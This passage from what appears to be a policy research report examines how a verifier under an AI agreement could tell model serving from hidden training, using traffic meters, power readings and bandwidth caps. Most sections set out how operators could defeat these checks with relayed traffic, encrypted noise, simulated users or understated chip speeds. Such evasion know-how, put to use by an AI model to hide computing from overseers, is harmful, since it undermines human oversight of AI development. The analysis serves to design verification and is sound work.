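Under a broad definition, which would include all computing that goes into making a model, the same "serving" verdict would be a serious miss. That definition would also be harder to apply, because a developer may produce synthetic text before deciding which model to train on it, and an operator can't know whether a customer will use ordinary answers for distillation. Generation for reinforcement learning seems easier to include, because the answers go straight to a known trainer within minutes or hours.

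Evaluations and document processing are unlikely to count as training under either definition, so flagging them would be a false alarm. Considering only large, long-running workloads should limit such false alarms. Baker and colleagues confine their survey to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and a verifier working to that standard could ignore a quiet spell of 11 hours. However, internal coding and research can go on for months. A limit on the operations used to train a particular model would not count them, but an agreement intended to slow AI development might have good reason to restrict research by AI agents. If such an agreement allowed a site to serve only outside customers, a verdict of "not serving" would be correct for every purely internal use.

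The table applies two rules to these cases, with 16,384 chips at each site except where a run occupies two sites. Under the volume rule, a site counts as serving if it exchanges at least 8 kilobytes per second per chip with the outside, the rate for plain text at 2,000 tokens per second. Under the ratio rule, it counts as serving if external traffic exceeds 10,000 bytes for every million bytes sent between racks or large groups of chips. The verdicts for the mixed cases assume the volumes worked out above.

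| Workload | External volume | Pattern | Volume rule | Ratio rule | Training under an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding, agents on site | Close to zero | Short instructions in, finished code out | Not serving | Not serving | No |
| Internal coding, agents in offices | Up to about 2 GB/s | Same as customers' coding agents | Serving | Serving | No |
| Synthetic data stored on site | Close to zero | None | Not serving | Not serving | Only under a broad definition |
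| Evaluations | Close to zero | Scores out at the end | Not serving | Not serving | No |
| Bulk document processing | 10 TB, then almost nothing | One inward burst | Serving for an hour, then not | Serving for an hour, then not | No |
| One run across two sites | 130 GB/s each way | Equal bursts in both directions every few seconds | Serving | Serving | Yes |
| Training with hourly checkpoint copies | Up to 18 GB/s out | Regular bulk copies | Serving | Not serving | Yes |
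| Training with continuous web collection | 1.2 GB/s in | Short requests out, pages in | Serving | Not serving | Yes |
| Agents trained on live websites, trainer on site | 1 GB/s in | Long, varied browsing sessions | Serving | Not serving | Yes |
| Remote generation, full weights | 0.13 GB/s out, 1.1 GB/s in | Answers out, large copies in every ten minutes | Serving | Not serving | Only under a broad definition |
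| Remote generation, compressed weights | 0.13 GB/s out, 0.01 GB/s in | Answers out, small updates in every ten minutes | Serving | Serving | Only under a broad definition |

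## How much computing the observed traffic can account for

A small fraction of a site's chips can produce enough traffic for the whole site to pass as a serving site. Under the volume rule, a site with 16,384 chips has to send only about 0.13 gigabytes per second in total. In NVIDIA's benchmark results from April 2026, the fastest GB300 system served DeepSeek-R1 at 8,064 tokens per second per chip. If each message carried one token, 82 such chips could send that much traffic, and the operator could use the other 16,302 for training.

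A more useful question is how many chips the traffic can account for. The computing left over limits how much hidden training the site could have done. Cankaya and colleagues similarly reason that if a verifier confirms enough declared work, the operator can't have had the time or free chips for much else. But their device only records traffic, and they leave the measurement of computing to other methods.

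### From bytes to chips

The calculation has three steps:

output tokens = outgoing bytes ÷ bytes per token

chip-hours explained = output tokens ÷ output tokens per chip-hour

unexplained remainder = chip-hours available − chip-hours explained

Suppose a site with 100,000 chips sends 8 gigabytes per second. If each token is sent in its own 200-byte message, that is 40 million tokens per second. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second, the traffic accounts for 20,000 chips and leaves 80,000 unexplained.

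At 4 bytes per token, the size of plain text, the same traffic would contain 2 billion tokens per second, enough to account for a million chips, ten times as many as the site has. At 40 bytes per token, it would account for exactly 100,000 chips. That size falls between five tokens per message, which would account for about 91,000 chips, and six, which would account for about 107,000. The verifier can therefore conclude little from the reading without knowing the format of the data at the meter.

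For the data center to send 8 gigabytes of plain text per second, each of its 100,000 chips would have to produce 20,000 tokens per second, more than even the preview Vera Rubin chips produced in the MLPerf server test. The verifier could therefore reject a claim that all the traffic was plain text, but wouldn't know what the other bytes were.

### How many chips the same tokens need

Even if the format is fixed at 200 bytes per token, the number of chips needed depends on the model, the hardware and the speed each user gets. The table shows how many chips it would take to produce 40 million output tokens per second under different conditions.

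| Model and chip | Conditions | Output tokens per second per chip | Chips explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GB200 | 286 tokens per second to each user | 30 | 1,300,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 | MLPerf server test | 259 | 154,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, B200 | 125 tokens per second to each user | 471 | 85,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, H200 | MLPerf server test | 556 | 72,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GB200 | 125 tokens per second to each user | 2,065 | 19,000 |
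| DeepSeek-R1, GB200 | 18 tokens per second to each user | 7,330 | 5,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GB300 | MLPerf server test | 8,064 | 5,000 |

The number of weights each model uses per token accounts for much of the difference between the two GB300 rows. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the standard approximation that processing a token takes two operations for each of these weights. Llama 3.1 405B uses 405 billion and DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion, so Llama needs about 11 times as much arithmetic per token. The measured speeds differ by a factor of 31, so the number of weights used doesn't by itself determine the number of chips.

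The GB200 and B200 rows come from SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, which used prompts and answers of equal length, so half of its reported tokens count as output. Giving each user a faster answer cut a GB200 chip's output by a factor of about 240. At 125 tokens per second per user, the GB200 chips produced 4.4 times as much as the B200 chips, largely because the GB200's fast links span a whole rack instead of a single server. A verifier would therefore need to know which chips the operator has and how it has connected them.

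The H200 figure, which NVIDIA reported in September 2025, is well below the assumed 2,000 tokens per second. It might now be higher with better software. SemiAnalysis reports a hundredfold improvement in 26 days for DeepSeek V4, a newer model with 1.6 trillion weights. If an operator declared a new model's speed in its first week and the verifier never checked again, later software updates could free most of the chips for training without changing the traffic.

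### Work that outgoing traffic doesn't show

Outgoing traffic also leaves out the prompts. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens in late 2025. About nine tenths of the tokens were in the prompts. A prompt token usually takes less time to process than an answer token takes to generate, but the total time spent on prompts can still be large.

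The verifier can estimate prompt length from incoming bytes, but not how much of each prompt the service had already processed and cached. With no reuse, the model would process 6,000 tokens for the average OpenRouter request. If it could reuse 96% of the prompt, as in the *TraceLab* records of coding agents, it would process about 800. There seems to be no published range for reuse across services.

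Hidden reasoning can make an even larger difference. At the illustrative ratio of nine hidden tokens for every visible one, the traffic in the example would explain 200,000 chips instead of 20,000. Published figures don't give a typical range here either. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) treats counting these tokens as an open problem, because customers may have to pay for reasoning they can't see. The company could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic code that commits it to a particular sequence of tokens. The code would prevent the company from changing the count afterwards, but wouldn't by itself prove that a model had produced the tokens.

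Operators also keep spare chips for busy hours. If average demand were half of peak demand, traffic would account for about half the chip-hours at a site built for the peak, even if the site only served models. An operator could use the spare capacity for training at night, as DeepSeek did openly with some of its chips. Hourly readings help detect this. At a site that only serves models, traffic in the busiest hour should account for nearly all the chips. Power use should also fall with traffic at night, unless the operator is using the chips for other work.

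### What declarations add

An operator could narrow these ranges by declaring the model, the message format and hourly counts of visible output tokens, hidden tokens, new prompt tokens and reused prompt tokens. The verifier could compare some of these numbers with the meter readings. In the example, 144 billion visible tokens per hour at 200 bytes each should produce 28.8 terabytes of outgoing traffic. If the operator claimed five times as many tokens for the same traffic, the messages would have to average 40 bytes per token, which should be easy to check from a sample. The verifier can't check the counts of hidden and reused tokens against the meter, so it would have to replay sampled requests.

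Baker and colleagues give a formula for the next step, from declared work to chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the declared calculation, which can range from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume a high value, so that an operator can't hide computing by working more efficiently than declared. But this can make honest serving look suspicious. A chip producing 2,000 tokens per second with 37 billion active weights performs about 150 trillion operations per second, or 15% of an H100's peak of roughly 1,000 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. If the verifier assumed 90% utilization, 20,000 such chips would count as only 3,300, and the other 16,700 would appear unexplained.

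Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilization achievable in practice instead, and helping operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. They note that some services legitimately give up efficiency to answer faster. A verifier could confirm this by using the service as an ordinary customer and timing the answers.

An operator with several kinds of hardware can also understate a site's capacity by claiming to have assigned work inefficiently. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 units of workload A or 200 of workload B, while a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that each server did the workload it is worse at, producing 100 units of each workload. In fact, each server did the one it is better at and needed only half the time. The verifier could prevent this by requiring the operator to declare an efficient assignment of work to hardware.

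### How large a training run could fit in the remainder

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that each H100 performed 368 trillion operations per second when training DeepSeek-V3, and each GB300 performed 1,233 trillion. If the 80,000 unexplained chips in the example were H100s running at that speed, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 39 days. Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 chips for 90 days implies a slower pace because they assumed less computing per chip.

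If declarations reduced the remainder to 10,000 chips, a tenth of the site, H100s would need more than ten months to reach 10^26 operations, but GB300s would need only about three. With a remainder of 1,000 chips, even GB300s would need over two and a half years. The actual times may be somewhat longer, because the H100 measurement used only 1,024 chips and larger runs tend to lose some speed. Spare chips scattered among serving racks would probably be even slower.

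The verifier would need very accurate estimates of serving speed to keep the remainder that small. If an operator declared that serving took 90,000 chips, a 10% error in the estimated speed per chip could hide about 9,000 chips used for something else.

### What power measurements add

Power use is a separate way to estimate how many chips are working. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) puts the power draw of a rack of 72 GB200 chips at about 120 to 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips would need roughly 170 to 190 megawatts when busy. If a site drew that much while its traffic accounted for only 20,000 chips, most of the other 80,000 were probably working too.

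It is much harder to work out how many operations the chips performed, as one of two October 2026 papers on power measurement found. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a power reading would fail to rule out:

hidden operations ≤ [declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) + uncertainty in overhead energy] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

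Overhead is the energy a chip uses without doing any declared work. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

The numbers in the formula come from measurements of matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 chip, using 60 combinations of number format, data location and data values. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly because of the number format. Once the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. An operator could do the declared work at the low end of this range and use the energy saved for hidden 8-bit operations, which use as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

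In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. It can exceed that capacity because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This upper limit may not be reachable in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues also built two actual runs with the same total energy, one of which included hidden work equal to 0.41 times capacity.

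The limit falls as the verifier learns more. The last column of the table shows the limit scaled up to 100,000 A100s, assuming all the hidden operations go towards training.

| What the verifier knows, cumulatively | Hidden work as a share of capacity | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and number format | up to 1.16 | 32 days |
| Energy of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | up to 0.34 | 109 days |
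| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured transformer layers | up to 0.071 | 522 days |
| The chip is never in its cold, idle state | up to 0.059 | 629 days |

The scaling is only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues haven't extended the calculation to a whole facility. They also read energy from a counter on the chip, which a real verifier couldn't trust. The second row requires observing the chip's clock speed, and they know of no deployable way to do so. Without that observation, the limit stays near 1. The third row assumes that the hidden work resembles the two layers they tested, but there may be useful work that uses less energy. Serving may be harder to constrain than their matrix multiplication, because memory speed limits decode and moving data also takes energy.

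Their calculation assumes that the declared work took place. User traffic could help support this assumption, and power readings could show whether the chips not needed for that traffic were idle.

The other October paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looks for the rhythm of training steps instead of measuring the amount of computing. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues found the training run in every trace, even when it made up only 20% of the load. They did not test smaller shares, so the result doesn't cover a mixed site that trains on only a tenth of its chips.

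Of eight ways to hide training's rhythm, only extreme variation in the work done per step was effective. The strongest version hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught 87% of these disguised runs within a day. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. The method has not been tested on data from a real facility, and the researchers built its model of inference power themselves. Energy storage between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal. Some legitimate batch processing has a similar rhythm and could cause false alarms.

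*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later tested whether a chip's supply current reveals training hidden in the capacity that serving leaves spare. Kimpson recorded the current of a single H200 during declared inference and idle time, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught every five-second window in which training shared the chip with inference. But when 18 windows of training were added to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, it missed one of these hidden runs completely and raised no alarms on declared work. The verifier would therefore have to control the reference recordings. The test used a small model with 168 million weights, and an alarm shows that the chip is doing undeclared work but not whether that work is training.

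### When the two estimates disagree

If power readings suggest that 90,000 chips are busy and traffic accounts for only 20,000, the verifier has good reason to ask what the other 70,000 are doing. They might be training, running internal coding agents, evaluations or hidden reasoning, or serving users less efficiently than the verifier assumed. Training would be more likely if the power readings showed the steady rhythm that training steps typically produce.

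Sometimes the traffic seems to require more chips than the power readings suggest are busy. The software may have become faster, the messages may contain filler, or chips at another site may have produced the answers. The verifier should then distrust the traffic estimate, because the site could be doing much less serving than the traffic suggests.

Even if the observed traffic seems to account for all of a site's computing, the operator could be hiding other work by understating how fast its chips run. Suppose each chip can produce 4,000 tokens per second, but the operator declares 2,000. If half of the site's 100,000 chips serve users at full speed, their traffic will appear to require all 100,000. The operator can train on the other half, and the power readings will correctly show that every chip is busy. The verifier could expose the false declaration by running the declared model on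 some of the operator's chips and measuring its speed.

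## Relayed traffic and simulated users

An operator that trains in secret can falsify its traffic as well as its declarations. It can relay requests to another site that answers them, send meaningless data, or run simulated users, which are programs that send requests to make a site look busy with customers. Some of these methods cost much more than others because they need AI chips.

Suppose an operator declares that 16,384 H100 chips all serve a model like DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 37 billion weights per token. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, with each token sent in its own message, a meter should record about 6.6 gigabytes leaving every second. The table shows what four kinds of deception would require to produce that reading, assuming that the site serves no real customers and uses all its spare chips for training.

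| What crosses the boundary | AI chips used at the site | Outside traffic | Which claims are false | Most promising check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' traffic, answered elsewhere | None | 6.6 GB/s out and about as much in | Some serving, mostly serving, no training | Matching incoming and outgoing flows |
| Meaningless encrypted data | None | 6.6 GB/s out | Some serving, mostly serving, no training | Inspecting the content |
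| Simulated users, answered by a small model | About 440 | 6.6 GB/s out, plus requests | Some serving, mostly serving, no training | Re-running sampled requests on the declared model |
| Simulated users, answered by the declared model | All 16,384 | 6.6 GB/s out, plus requests | Some serving and mostly serving, but not "no training" | Tracing clients and payments |

### Real traffic answered somewhere else

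A relay forwards traffic to another site that does the computing, as legitimate gateways also do. At the example site, a relay would need some ordinary servers and about half the capacity of one 100-gigabit link. The operator would still need about 16,384 chips at the other site, so it would save no chips overall. The deception makes sense only if the verifier isn't watching the other site or counts the same work at both sites.

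A relay receives each answer before sending it on, so its incoming and outgoing totals should be nearly equal. In a chat service with DeepSeek's proportions, incoming data would be only about 7% of outgoing data. But this ratio doesn't always distinguish the two. Coding agents send a service several times as much data as they receive from it, and a relay that takes in plain text and sends out one token per message has far less incoming than outgoing traffic. In such cases, the verifier would have to match individual flows by their timing. Re-encrypting an answer changes its bytes but not necessarily its timing, although shared connections and added delays can hide the timing.

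Flow matching also fails if the answers arrive over an unmetered link. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring of the building rules out such a link. A verifier with access to the building could also try a more direct test by closing the outside links for a few minutes and submitting requests at the site's own gateway. If the site can't answer them, it depends on another site. If it can, it has a working model, but the verifier still doesn't know whether customers' requests are answered there on an ordinary day.

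Company-wide records could reveal whether the same traffic is being counted at two sites. If each site appears to serve all of the company's customers, at least one of them is probably relaying requests.

### Meaningless data

Sending meaningless data is the simplest deception, because it needs no model or users, only machines to send the data and machines elsewhere to receive it. Good encryption makes all data look random, so a meter at the boundary can't distinguish an encrypted answer from encrypted noise of the same size and timing. Network engineers already generate meaningless traffic for testing. *Towards Easy and Realistic Network Infrastructure Testing for Large-scale Machine Learning* (2025) describes a tool that sends messages of the same sizes as in a real training run but fills them with meaningless data. Network switches treat these messages the same way as real ones. The tool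 imitates internal traffic, but meaningless data can imitate traffic across the boundary in the same way.

The ratio test makes this deception more expensive. If the spare chips train a model the way Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, they send about 17 terabytes per second between groups of 128 chips. The site would have to exchange about 167 gigabytes per second with the outside to exceed 10,000 external bytes per million internal ones. Two 400-gigabit links running almost full in both directions could carry that, and they would cost little compared with the chips. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, so 16,384 of them would cost about $490 million.

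But 167 gigabytes per second is about 25 times what the declared service should send. Each chip would have to produce about 51,000 tokens per second, three times the rate of the preview Vera Rubin chips in the MLPerf server test. A verifier who checks both the ratio and the highest plausible volume would notice this false traffic, but a verifier who checks only one might miss it. The operator could respond by declaring a model spread over many servers, for which a low ratio is normal. The verifier could then check whether the internal volume fits that design.

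Inspecting even a small sample of the decrypted content would immediately expose noise, so meaningless data is mainly a problem for versions of the traffic test that don't examine content.

### Simulated users and a cheap model

If the verifier can read some of the traffic, the operator needs plausible requests and answers. Simulated users running on ordinary computers can send the requests, and a small model can answer them. A model with 1 billion weights needs about 1/37 as much arithmetic as the declared model, so about 440 chips could produce the site's expected output, leaving more than 97% of the chips free for training. Fewer chips could be free in practice, because memory speed also limits decode.

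Someone reading samples of the traffic would find sensible conversations. Poor answers might raise suspicion, but a small model can handle many everyday requests. The verifier could buy the service anonymously and test its quality, but this would not reveal the small model if the operator used it only for its own simulated users and sent unfamiliar customers to the declared model. Rerunning sampled requests on the declared model is a stronger check, because the recorded answers should match if that model produced them.

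Baker and colleagues discuss this deception as one of several ways to exaggerate declared computing. An operator might declare a model whose answers can be predicted with less computing, perhaps after designing the model to make that possible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the operator to reproduce the model's intermediate results as well as its final answers. An operator might also claim to have run the same work more often than it did. A serving site could do this by resending stored answers, which takes almost no AI computing. The verifier could look for near-duplicates and require the operator to use caching sensibly, so that honest operators rarely repeat work.

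In a related trick, the operator declares code containing calculations that don't affect the result, then never performs them. Baker and colleagues expect this to be harder to counter. They suggest inspecting the code automatically and checking whether the model is as capable as would be expected from its declared computing.

### Simulated users and the declared model

If the declared model really answers the simulated users, the chips have to do the declared work. Suppose the operator wants to train on 10,000 of its 16,384 chips. The other 6,384 can answer simulated users, producing about 2.6 gigabytes of traffic per second. Once the verifier knows the true speed of the chips, that traffic accounts for only 6,384 of them. To account for the other 10,000, the operator would have to stop training on them and use them to answer more requests.

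This deception therefore uses up the computing capacity it was meant to hide. The customers are invented, but the chips really are doing what the operator says they are. If an agreement restricts only computing that changes a model's weights, invented customers would matter little as long as answering them took up nearly all the chips. They would matter if the agreement allowed only commercial services, or if the operator used the apparent demand to justify buying more chips.

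The chips' work may still be useful to the operator. Simulated users could send the tasks that a reinforcement-learning run needs, and the operator could send the answers to a trainer at another site. Simulated users could also request synthetic data. In both cases the operator wants the answers anyway, so simulating the users would add little expense beyond the bandwidth. Under a broad definition of training, the site would be doing prohibited work while passing a test that proved its chips were running the declared model.

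Operators can also serve simulated users only while the verifier is measuring. If the verifier measures for one week in every ten, the deception takes a tenth of the site's time, and the chips can train models for the rest. Continuous metering prevents this, as long as the verifier checks samples from the whole period.

### What a pass is worth when the operator adapts

In the earlier illustration, 95% of serving sites and 5% of training sites passed the traffic test, so a pass raised the probability that a site was serving from 50% to 95%. An operator that knows the test can change its site's traffic until the site passes. If training sites passed 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, and a pass would raise the probability from 50% to only about 54%. If other evidence had put the probability at 10%, a pass would raise it to just under 12%.

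A failure would still be informative, because training sites would fail 20% of the time and serving sites 5%. It would raise a 50% prior probability that a site is training to 80%. But a training site whose operator can rehearse with its own meters would probably fail less than 20% of the time.

The same problem affects other signals. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports that its classifier was 98.2% accurate overall but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulated power readings, an operator could hide from tests for a fixed rhythm in 88% of five-minute windows by varying the work in each training step, without slowing the chips.

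Their own method, which follows a changing rhythm, benefits from longer observation because a disguise that works in one window may fail in the next. Against the most effective disguise, passing a single five-minute test would raise the probability that a site is not training from 50% to only about 58%, while passing a full day of tests would raise it to at least 88%. But repeating the traffic test would add little, because a well-built relay or stream of noise looks much the same every day.

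A different kind of check, such as a content check, would add more evidence. Suppose honest sites pass the content check 95% of the time, disguised training sites pass it 10% of the time, and its errors are independent of the traffic test's. Passing both tests would then raise the probability that a site is serving models from 50% to about 92%, with nearly all of the increase coming from the content check.

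### Fake viewers and fake storage customers

Online advertising has dealt with simulated demand for decades, because websites earn money when people see or click on ads. In a 2014 study, the US Association of National Advertisers and the security company White Ops attributed 11% of display-ad views and 23% of video-ad views to bots. Such figures include only detected false traffic, so the true rates may be higher.

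Two ad fraud schemes that US prosecutors described in 2018 show that the origin of client traffic proves little about whether the users are real. In one, Methbot, the defendants rented more than 1,900 servers in commercial data centers and over 650,000 internet addresses. Their programs simulated mouse movements, stopped videos midway and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. In the other, 3ve, the operators used more than 1.7 million infected computers belonging to ordinary people and businesses, so the addresses were genuine. According to the prosecutors, each scheme ran for more than two years, and advertisers paid over $7 million to Methbot and over $29 million to 3ve for views that never happened.

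Filecoin is a closer parallel because it pays providers more for having customers. Its members provide storage space in return for digital tokens. Filecoin's *Verified deals* explains that storage holding data from approved clients counts ten times as much as other storage when the network distributes rewards. The people who vet clients give each approved client a quota. Providers therefore have an incentive to find clients, whether real or fake.

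*Is Filecoin Plus essential for Filecoin* (Tom, Vik and colleagues, August 2023) reported that such deals had grown from less than 1% of newly added storage to around 90% in a year. The paper modeled the profits of honest and dishonest providers under many assumptions about costs and income, but did not measure how many deals were false. When cheating carried no penalty, it was the most profitable strategy in 80% of the scenarios, and honest storage for approved clients was in the rest. The cheating provider saved money by not looking for clients, not storing an extra copy of the data and using less bandwidth.

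Payment records were of little help in detecting false clients, because a lack of payment was not a sign of fraud. Coinbase's *Filecoin FIL dissecting storage market incentives* reports that the extra rewards let providers charge their clients very little, and typically nothing. *What is Direct Data Onboarding (aka Direct FIL+)?*, a description of planned changes to the software, notes that most deals involved no payment on the network's public ledger.

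Tests of the service itself looked more promising. Tom and colleagues also modeled a dishonest provider that stored the extra copy and paid for the bandwidth needed to pass tests of whether clients could retrieve their data. Honest storage became the better choice when the model included those costs or a penalty for cheating. Using the declared model to answer simulated users is similar, because passing the test requires most of the work of serving real users.

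Putting such tests into practice has been slower. Filecoin Foundation's *How FIDL is Enhancing Transparency and Accountability in Fil+* reports progress in directing the quota to good deals, but calls retrieval a continuing challenge. By the end of 2025, the people who vet clients were supposed to test downloads throughout a deal, according to Filecoin Foundation's *Fil+ December 2025 Monthly Update*. Reiers's *Daybreak*, a 2026 proposal to phase out the tenfold bonus, cites estimates that a "substantial portion" of the approved data may not be retrievable, but gives no percentage. A rival proposal, described in *Filecoin Incentive Reform*, would give every provider the bonus. Under either plan, the network would stop basing these rewards on whether a client is approved.

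### False customers of AI companies

AI companies have also dealt with false customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns by Chinese developers, including the MiniMax campaign mentioned earlier. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The developers hid their identities and bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

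Anthropic linked the accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and other details attached to the requests. Very similar prompts also arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. These clues would help detect simulated users too, but Anthropic could see the accounts and prompts and wanted to find the linked accounts, whereas under an agreement the suspected operator would hold those records. The published figures cover only the campaigns Anthropic found, so they don't show what share it missed.

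Even this large operation was small compared with a data center's output. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the 16,384-chip site could have answered all 16 million in about 16 minutes. Keeping the site busy for the 67 days of a Llama-sized training run would take about 95 billion exchanges. A program could vary the wording of the requests and take their subjects from public documents, but giving that many exchanges believable histories and paying customers would be much harder.

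### When the adversary is a state

These comparisons are weaker when the adversary is a state. Filecoin providers and advertising fraudsters want to make money, so a check can stop them by making fraud unprofitable. A state that considers a secret model vital to its security could accept the loss. It could also register companies, issue genuine identity documents and assign home internet addresses, all things that private fraudsters have to steal or forge. Payments are also weak evidence if the state funds both the customers and the operator, since the money only circulates among them.

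A state can pay for false customers, but it can't get around the limit on its chips in the same way, because a chip that is running the declared model to answer those customers can't be used for training at the same time. Checks that force the operator to use computing time should therefore be harder for a state to defeat than checks that only cost it money.

### When real demand is convincing

Large, lasting and varied demand from known customers is still hard to fake. If each chip handled as much traffic as DeepSeek's chips did on average in February 2025, a site with 16,384 chips would need about nine times DeepSeek's entire demand to stay busy. Real customers on that scale leave evidence outside the operator's control, such as their own accounts, complaints during outages and products that depend on the service. A bank or software company in the verifier's country could confirm its usage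 directly.

Heim and colleagues suggest that companies renting out large amounts of computing could adopt the enhanced checks that banks make on risky clients, including reports on the clients' ultimate owners. A verifier could apply the same checks to an operator's largest customers. The number of people involved matters too. Discussing compromised suppliers of training data, Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower program may help if enough parties take part. By the same reasoning, a few state-owned customers would probably keep a secret more easily than thousands of independent ones.

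Known customers can show that a company serves a model, but not which of its sites runs the model. The verifier has to connect the customers' requests to the site, because a site can relay genuine requests to be processed elsewhere. Once the verifier has done this, a fairly small number of independent customers can be enough to support a claim that the site does some serving. To support a claim that the site mostly serves models, their requests must also account for most of its computing.

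Ruling out significant training is still hardest at large sites. If verified customers account for 95% of the chips, the remaining 5% would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations at a site with 16,384 H100s, but about 105 days at a site with 600,000.

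## Limiting external bandwidth to permit serving and block training

Some researchers propose that a verifier cap the bandwidth between a group of chips and everything else just above what users need, leaving too little for training. They propose this instead of looking for user traffic because an operator can fake heavy traffic but can't send more data than its links will carry. If the chips have only one slow link to everything else, they can't exchange data quickly with the rest of the site unless someone installs another link.

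The cap has to apply to parts of the site rather than the site as a whole. Meta's Llama 3 405B run needed only about 11 megabytes of training text per second on average, so a cap on the site's external links would barely have affected it. The proposals therefore draw the boundary around each pod, so that gradients passing between pods count as external traffic.

A cap on a pod's external bandwidth could show that its chips aren't taking part in a large training run spread over many pods. This is close to the claim that a site does no training, which is the claim that traffic readings support worst. The cap can't show that the pod serves anyone, because its chips could be idle or working for the operator.

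*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues about fixed sets of chips that owners couldn't easily connect to other chips. Scher and Thiergart worked out how to get a similar effect with chips already in use by changing the network equipment around them.

### The gap between gradients and tokens

Scher and Thiergart base their example on Llama 3.1 405B, with pods of 128 H100 chips, the number that held each copy of the model for most of Meta's run. In ordinary training, each pod has to send and receive a full gradient at every step:

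810 gigabytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second in each direction

For a pod that serves users, Scher and Thiergart assume that the operator sends each token as a number instead of as text. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits, or slightly over two bytes, are enough to identify any of them. Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, which gives 40,000 for the whole pod:

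40,000 tokens × 17 bits = 680,000 bits, or 85 kilobytes, per second

Writing answers is slower and would take only about 17 kilobytes per second. Scher and Thiergart use the higher figure, for a pod that does almost nothing except read prompts. On these numbers, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving.

An operator could narrow the gap with low-communication training. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their changes. The operator can also compress the changes before sending them. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment in which a model with 150 million weights trained about as well when its copies communicated 500 times less often. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than normal when its copies communicated 125 times less often. Another team compressed gradients 117-fold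 without harming the result, but only in fine-tuning.

Based on this evidence, Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. Each pod would then exchange about 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes per second. They acknowledge that multiplying the two reductions is imprecise.

The suggested cap is 1 megabit per second in each direction, or 125 kilobytes per second. That is about 1.5 times what serving needs and about a hundredth of what low-communication training needs. Under the cap, each training exchange that would otherwise take up to ten minutes would take 18 hours. Links between racks in leading AI data centers run at 100 to 800 gigabits per second, according to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*.

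The cap would also slow a run that uses pipeline parallelism, which splits the model's layers among pods. The pods then pass on intermediate results for each token, and these results are much smaller than gradients but much larger than tokens. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the result for each token is a list of 5,000 two-byte numbers, so a 1-megabit-per-second link can carry 12.5 lists per second. Even if compression and other savings raised that to 1,250 per second, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

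### Loading the model and guarding the link

At 1 megabit per second, a full gradient would take 75 days to cross the link. But an honest operator has to load the model's weights over the same link before serving anyone, and the weights are the same size, so loading them would also take 75 days.

Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch between a slow link and a fast one. The pod would normally have only the slow link, but the operator could switch to the fast one for large transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the fast link would deliver the model's weights in about 16 seconds. Inspectors and security cameras would check the switch's position.

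The fast setting needs safeguards of its own because it could carry data other than the declared model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them to the pod. They also point out that loading a model only moves data into the pod, while pods that train together must also send data out.

The verifier must also make sure the capped link is the only one. Scher and Thiergart warn that a hidden radio link of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a training run. They suggest that the verifier enclose each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals, and monitor the supply of network equipment. The operator would have to allow this physical access but wouldn't have to reveal its code, weights or users' messages. The verifier would need to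 know only the volume of data, whereas the fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues describe records what passes through it.

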